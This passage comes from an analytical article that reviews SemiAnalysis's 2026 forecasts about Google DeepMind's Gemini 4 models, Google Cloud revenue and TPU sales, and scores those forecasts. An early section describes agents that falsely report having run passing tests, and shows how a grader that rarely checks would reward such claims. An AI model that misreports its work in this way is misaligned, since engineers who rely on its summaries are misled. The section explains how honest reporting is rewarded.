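However, good code is partly a matter of judgement, and a model also learns its grader's mistakes. For example, if the grader scores small changes too highly, the model may learn to patch a problem it should have fixed properly.

### Rewarding honest reports

Johnson said that his team also grades what the model reports about its work. An agent that has spent an hour on a task usually ends with a short summary, and a busy engineer may read nothing else. Google's grading system compares this summary with a log of what the model did. A model that finishes half of a hard task and says so can still get part of the reward, but one that reports that all the tests passed when it never ran them gets a severe penalty.

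An example with invented scores shows why the check matters. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, an honest report of a half-finished one earns 0.4, and a false claim of success loses 1 point if the grader detects it and earns 1 point if it doesn't. If the grader detects a share *p* of false claims, a false claim earns 1 − 2*p* points on average. That is more than 0.4 whenever *p* is below 30%, so a grader that rarely detects false claims would train the model to make them. Checking the log raises *p* because the log shows whether the tests ran.

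Johnson gave results from a difficult internal Google engineering evaluation. The baseline model made things up in 8% of cases, Hydrogen in about 3% and Carbon in about 1.5%. If each case was a whole task, Carbon still made something up in about 15 of every 1,000 tasks.

The baseline was probably not Argon. Google had said that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests, whereas Carbon's 1.5% is less than a fifth of the baseline's 8%. The two measures may differ, but it seems more likely that the baseline was an older model. If so, the figures show how much Google had improved since that model and don't show how Carbon compares with Claude or GPT.

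They also come from the same team that trained the models to pass this kind of check. A model can learn what a particular grader looks for and still mislead people in ways the grader misses. Artificial Analysis independently found that Carbon guesses much less than its main rivals when it doesn't know a fact, which offers some support. But that test uses factual questions, and a model that answers them carefully could still exaggerate how much of a task it has finished.

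### How much does Gemini help to build Gemini?

Kavukcuoglu's boldest explanation, which he gave to the Financial Times, is that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind both Gemini's recent jump in ability and the faster pace of releases. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) describes his claim as meaning that models increasingly help to develop their successors. Kavukcuoglu had also discussed the subject with the mathematician Hannah Fry on 19 November, in a Google DeepMind podcast episode (Google DeepMind, 2026).

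Kavukcuoglu gave the newspaper no figure for the effect. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that his claim doesn't mean Gemini can develop the next generation on its own. Xataka adds that he didn't explain how Google applies the method and didn't credit it with all of the progress. He also said that Google would never completely give up human oversight, because it feared losing control of a superintelligence.

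AI models can help with parts of the work. In 2025 Google presented AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that made one key component of Gemini's architecture run 23% faster, according to Xataka. The benefit to the whole model depends on how much of the training time that component takes up. If it takes up 5%, the speedup saves only about 1% of the total. Many small savings would add up, and each would leave researchers with more computing power for the next attempt.

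Pichai gave a more dramatic example in July, when he told investors that Antigravity had put a Chrome browser team on track to finish a two-year project in three months. That was ordinary software development, however. AI researchers also write a lot of code, but then they must wait for experiments to run on scarce chips, and faster coding does little to shorten that wait.

Google's rivals have the same kind of help. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software, according to Xataka. Self-improvement can therefore help explain why the whole industry is moving faster, but it explains Google's recovery only if Google gained more from it than OpenAI and Anthropic did.

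Google's researchers may have gained more from Gemini's improvement at coding in the autumn than their competitors did from their own tools, because they started from further behind. Google's models were weak at coding in the summer, so its researchers had less capable assistants unless they used a rival's. The improvement could hardly have helped much with the original design of Gemini 4, because pretraining began when Google's own coding models were still poor. If Kavukcuoglu is right, the effect was probably greatest in post-training and in the quick succession of models that followed Argon.

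## Which of the August claims failed, and which held?

SemiAnalysis was wrong about Google's models and right about Google's cloud business. Evidence on both arrived on the same day, 28 October, when Google announced Carbon and Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. By early December the six main claims stood like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
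| 1. DeepMind is no longer a frontier lab | Failed | Fair to the models on sale in August, but wrong by the end of September |
| 2. Its odds of reaching the state of the art again are zero | Failed | Carbon led a broad index in late October, though only briefly |
| 3. Gemini is eighth or ninth, and Gemini 4 will not reverse the decline | First half roughly held, second half failed | Gemini 4 took Google back into the top three |
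| 4. Meta and SpaceX will probably pass Google by the end of 2026 | Open | Both are behind, with less than four weeks left |
| 5. Google has cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro | Held | The model never came out |
| 6. Google Cloud's yearly growth will exceed 100% | Held | Growth was 103% in the third quarter; a further forecast for 2027 is open |

SemiAnalysis's ranking of Google as eighth or ninth was harsh but close, since Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis put Google sixth or seventh in August. SemiAnalysis was also right about Gemini 3.5 Pro. Shortly before Gemini 4 came out, Bloomberg reported that Google had abandoned 3.5 Pro, in a story Business Standard carried as *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*.

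### Two readings of "state of the art"

Whether the August article was wrong to give Google zero odds of reaching the state of the art depends on what counts as reaching it. One easy standard is ranking first on a single broad index at some point, which Google did on 28 October, less than twelve weeks after the article appeared.

A strict standard would require Google to be first on most measures for months. Google has not come close. Carbon led by one point for three weeks at most, and no Gemini 4 model has led the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this standard the claim is still open, and because it has no end date, events could never confirm it.

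The easy standard fits the article better because SemiAnalysis wrote that Google would not reach the state of the art *again*. It was counting Gemini 3 Pro as the first time, and that lead was short too. In *23 November 2025*, the technology analyst Evans (2025) called Gemini 3 state of the art and expected another such model "in a month or two". Xataka's *DeepMind ya no es un laboratorio frontera* says Gemini 3 Pro was probably the best model in the world for some weeks. A few weeks at the top should therefore count in 2026 as well.

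The claim that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab fairly described Google's products in August. In July, Axios had noted that no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. But SemiAnalysis made the claim about the laboratory, which was then training Gemini 4, and by 30 September Artificial Analysis again counted Google among the top three. The claim holds only under the hard standard, which requires a frontier lab to be first on most measures. At most one company can meet that standard, so it would also disqualify at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably both.

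Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came near the top, but not first, on SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 difficult tasks from fields such as programming, finance, law and biology. According to Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12%, Carbon 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. If every task counts equally, Carbon was about two tasks behind Opus. Carbon cost $16.29 per task, compared with $51.41 for Opus.

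Carbon got that rank partly because some rival models refuse or limit requests that involve exploiting security flaws, which lowers their scores. When SemiAnalysis left out the tasks on cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, GPT-6 Astra moved into first place, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also passed Carbon.

Some experienced users rate Google's models higher than the indexes do. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in late November, one user said Neon had solved problems that no other model could, not even Claude Fable 5.2. The journalist Kelsey Piper found Carbon and Neon unbeatable at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis of it, but much preferred OpenAI's Astra for fiction. In early December Mowshowitz was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. Google may therefore be the best at certain kinds of work while other companies lead overall.

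### Meta and SpaceX

Neither Meta nor SpaceX has caught up with Google's best Gemini 4 models. When Carbon came out with 59 points on the Artificial Analysis index, Meta's Muse Wonder had 50, the same as Argon, and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 had 34. Neon has since raised Google's best score to 61. Meta could conceivably close a gap of about ten points with one new release in December, but SpaceX would need an extraordinary one.

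Meta's Muse Wonder and SpaceX's Grok 4.7 both beat Google's Carbon at knowledge work. Playtech also reports that Meta's Muse models have a large lead in the cybersecurity part of GDPx, the area Google emphasised most when it announced Carbon. Meta looks like a serious competitor with an uneven model. Mowshowitz was much harsher about SpaceX, writing in November that it "should probably give up and serve the compute", meaning that it should rent out its computers instead.

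A forecast for "the end of this year" most naturally describes where the companies will stand then, and on that reading this one will probably fail. But if one moment at the top is enough to refute the zero, it would be inconsistent to judge this forecast only by the position on 31 December. Meta and SpaceX were ahead of Google in August, which could be enough to confirm it. Hill-Smith, who has no stake in SemiAnalysis's forecasts, also placed both ahead of Google then.

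### Google Cloud

SemiAnalysis did much better on the cloud business. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $30.7 billion, 103% more than a year before. Analysts had expected $28.7 billion, according to *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (Infobae, 2026). That would have meant growth of about 89%.

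The profit margin forecast also held. SemiAnalysis expected Google Cloud to keep 35 to 40 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's operating profit as $11.12 billion, or 36 cents per dollar of revenue.

Growth above 100% was not very hard to predict, however, because growth was already speeding up. Capital Brief reported the first-quarter figure.

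| Quarter of 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth from a year before |
|---|---|---|
| First | $20.0 billion | 63% |
| Second | $24.8 billion | 82% |
| Third | $30.7 billion | 103% |

Growth rose by 19 percentage points between the first and second quarters, so simply adding another 19 points would have given a forecast of 101% for the third. SemiAnalysis deserves more credit for its explanation that Google would sell complete TPU systems and book the full price as revenue.

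Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told investors that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth. He said growth without them was also very strong, but Haranas quotes no figure from him. Revenue was only about $0.4 billion above the level needed for 100% growth. SemiAnalysis had estimated TPU system sales at $1.2 billion in the previous quarter, so the rest of the business almost certainly grew by less than 100%.

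The forecast for 2027 was bolder, with percentage growth "into the mid 100s". Cloud revenue has grown about 24% quarter over quarter twice in a row. If that pace held through the end of 2027, revenue for the year would be roughly 135% higher than in 2026. Growth would have to speed up a little to reach 150%, but it could slow to about 8% a quarter in 2027 and still match the 64% annual growth that bank analysts expected in August.

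SemiAnalysis also expected more big TPU deals soon, and they came. Michael Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* reports that in the week of Alphabet's results, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle agreed to offer them to its own cloud customers, and Anthropic disclosed in a filing that about $400 billion of its computing commitments were tied to TPUs. The newsletter also includes one analyst's estimate of $138 billion in TPU sales for 2028. SemiAnalysis expected $120 billion as early as the end of 2027, so it may have been too optimistic about the timing.

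The article's subtitle called DeepMind's long-term failure the cloud's short-term gain. So far Google's cloud business has gained without DeepMind failing, partly because Google has spent more on both. Infobae reported that Google invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter, mostly in data centres and AI chips, about $9 billion more than the cash its business brought in. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* quotes Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, as expecting investment to rise significantly again in 2027. Google can't outspend its cash flow forever, so it may yet have to choose between DeepMind and the cloud.

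Four months is too short to judge SemiAnalysis's long-term worry about chips, but later estimates make it look more serious. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects OpenAI to seek about 12 million TPUs in 2028 and 2029 and Anthropic about 14 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*. Kuo puts total shipments in those two years at 30 to 33 million. If Google met both orders in full, about four fifths of its TPUs would go to Gemini's two strongest competitors. Kuo also expects Google to move its own expansion to a newer generation of chips while those customers keep using the older one, so DeepMind might get fewer chips but better ones.

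### What a forecast of zero costs

Forecasters grade probabilities with scoring rules, which assign a penalty once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gave an event probability *p*, the penalty under the logarithmic rule is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't.

| Probability given | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it doesn't | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't |
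|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 0% | infinite | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By the easy standard, Google reached the state of the art again, so SemiAnalysis's forecast of zero gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no number of good forecasts elsewhere can offset. A forecast of 5% would also have been bad, but its penalty would have been 3.0, which a few good forecasts could offset. If Google had never recovered, forecasting zero instead of 5% would have improved SemiAnalysis's score by only 0.05.

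The Brier rule penalizes a forecast of zero much less than the logarithmic rule does, scoring it only 0.0975 worse than a forecast of 5%. That small difference makes sense if the forecast only has to be roughly right. The logarithmic rule suits someone who will act on the number. A person who really believed the odds were zero should have been willing to bet a house against one dollar that Google would never lead again.

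A forecaster who meant zero literally also could not have changed his mind, whatever Carbon scored. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any factor is still zero. Dylan Patel did change his mind, which suggests that he never thought the odds were exactly zero.

The number was even harder to defend because the claim had no end date. If each new flagship Gemini had a 10% chance of being the best model in the world, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the next ten would be the best is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A low probability for Gemini 4 alone would have been reasonable in August, but SemiAnalysis was also ruling out every later model.

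The best defence is that "zero" was a figure of speech for a very small chance. SemiAnalysis itself wrote "basically zero" further down the article. If it meant 1%, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, which is still about 50% higher than the penalty for 5%.

But the article was more careful in other forecasts, calling the one about Meta and SpaceX "likely" and giving those about cloud in dollars and percentages. Readers who pay for numbers could fairly take "zero" as a literal estimate, and Xataka told its own readers that the probability of Google competing with the best "is zero".

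On the same day, Albergotti wrote that Google "may never take the LLM lead again". Because of the word "may", neither Carbon's brief lead nor another ten years without a lead could have refuted that claim. Giving Google a 5% chance of retaking the lead would have been more informative to clients than Albergotti's wording, and would have done SemiAnalysis much less harm than the wording it used.

### Where the reasoning went wrong

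Kan and colleagues drew their boldest inference from the change of leaders, which they wrote was "obviously" not what people excited about Google's next flagship would do. But Google had begun pretraining Gemini 4 at least two weeks before the announcement, and the people who left had other reasons to go. In its August piece *Google*, the newsletter 94040 drew the opposite conclusion, calling the loss of top researchers probably necessary and "bullish for Gemini". One DeepMind engineer told Fortune that colleagues had "very mixed" views of the reshuffle and that some wondered whether Hassabis would end up leaving altogether.

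Evidence that fits both outcomes should move a forecast only a little. Suppose someone thought in July that Gemini 4 had a 30% chance of reaching the top, and that departures like these were twice as likely if the model was poor. After the departures, the chance should fall to about 18%. For it to fall to 1%, the departures would have to be about 42 times as likely with a poor model as with a good one, and the article gives no evidence of a ratio near that.

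SemiAnalysis also judged Google's next model by its previous ones. That approach is often sensible, and it would have worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, which stayed near the top all year. It works badly when a company is about to replace its base model, as Google had said it was. The same reasoning had misled people about Google a year earlier. Evans recalled in November 2025 that commentators had recently considered Google doomed and Pichai the new Steve Ballmer, the Microsoft chief executive whom many blamed for missing the rise of smartphones.

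SemiAnalysis had heard that Gemini 3.5 Pro was disappointing, and Google's decision to abandon that model suggests that industry gossip was a better source than the joke on the apology form implies. But SemiAnalysis wrongly treated rumours about 3.5 Pro as evidence about Gemini 4. Even people inside Google disagreed about Gemini 4 just before its release. One employee told Bloomberg that the company had tested it rigorously and denied that it struggled with messy, real-world coding.

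### How much of the diagnosis was right

SemiAnalysis could reasonably say that it was right about Google's problems and wrong only about whether Google would overcome them. Arthur Douillard, the DeepMind researcher whose post prompted the apology form, granted that some of the problems had been real. Much of the account also fits what happened at Google in the spring and summer. ifanr writes that limited computing power and disagreements between project leaders had left coding with too few resources, which supports the complaint about how Google divided its chips.

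Other parts of the diagnosis have held up less well. Google would hardly have put so many chips into its largest pretraining run if it lacked the conviction to compete. Its slow, bureaucratic culture presumably changed little between August and October, yet it released four models in seven weeks. Culture may explain why Google was late with coding agents, but it evidently didn't stop Google from catching up.

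Even a correct list of a company's problems doesn't justify a forecast of permanent decline without evidence that the company can't fix them. Google's managers already knew about the most important problem, the weakness in coding, which Pichai had admitted to investors in July.

The article may have helped a little to make its own forecast fail, since Douillard's team kept it on their desks as motivation. But that can't explain much of Gemini 4's success, because the base model was already in training and the engineers, who had spent months working long hours to catch up, already knew they were behind.

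### SemiAnalysis's record on Google

SemiAnalysis first became widely known for its Google coverage in 2023, when it published a leaked memo by a Google researcher, who argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage, because freely available models were catching up. SemiAnalysis had found the memo on a public Discord server, according to a copy of a Verge report on techyes. Hassabis told The Verge that he thought the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. Publishing the memo was a scoop, so it is weak evidence of the firm's skill at forecasting.

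The firm made the forecast that Sam Altman mocked that August, when Patel and Nishball (2023) put "Gemini Smashes GPT-4 By 5X" in the headline of *Google Gemini Eats The World*. A passage reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Google Gemini Eats The World* shows that "5X" referred to computing power. The firm predicted that Google would use five times as much for pretraining as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and could reach a hundred times as much by the end of 2024. But many readers, including Business Insider in *AI bros are at war* (2023), took the headline as a claim about quality. Google announced its first Gemini models that December, and the largest performed about as well as GPT-4.

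In the 2023 article, Patel and Nishball also wondered whether Google had "the stomach" to release its models to the public without stripping them of creativity or harming its existing business. Their forecast was still optimistic, but a similar worry about timidity became the main argument of the pessimistic forecast in 2026.

The firm's record on chips is much stronger. In September 2025 it reported that Anthropic would take at least a million TPUs, and Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October. In early November it named Meta as a large TPU customer, and later that month it pointed out that it had done so weeks before others. Counting the cloud forecast of 2026, it has made several good calls on who buys Google's chips. It has made two forecasts about the quality of Google's models, one too optimistic and one too pessimistic. Those are too few to measure skill, but they give no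 reason to trust the firm as much on models as on hardware.

SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, which may help explain both the accuracy and the tone. In the same 2025 article, it boasted that its institutional clients had had "plenty of heads up" about a big move in AI shares, and then gave its sales address. These clients gain nothing from a forecast everyone already believes, so a research firm has reason to stress its disagreements with the consensus. They can also check a revenue forecast against the next quarterly results, and may cancel their subscriptions if it is wrong. A claim about which laboratory will have the best model is harder to trade on and easier to leave vague. The August article fits this pattern, with detailed figures for the cloud and a slogan for Gemini, though SemiAnalysis might have written the slogan for fun even if it had nothing to sell.

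SemiAnalysis does not appear to have published a longer correction by early December. Patel's personal apology and the one-word change on the form were about the quality of Gemini 4, and the GDPx results ranked Carbon second in the world. None of these included new odds for Google or an explanation of which August arguments the firm still believes.
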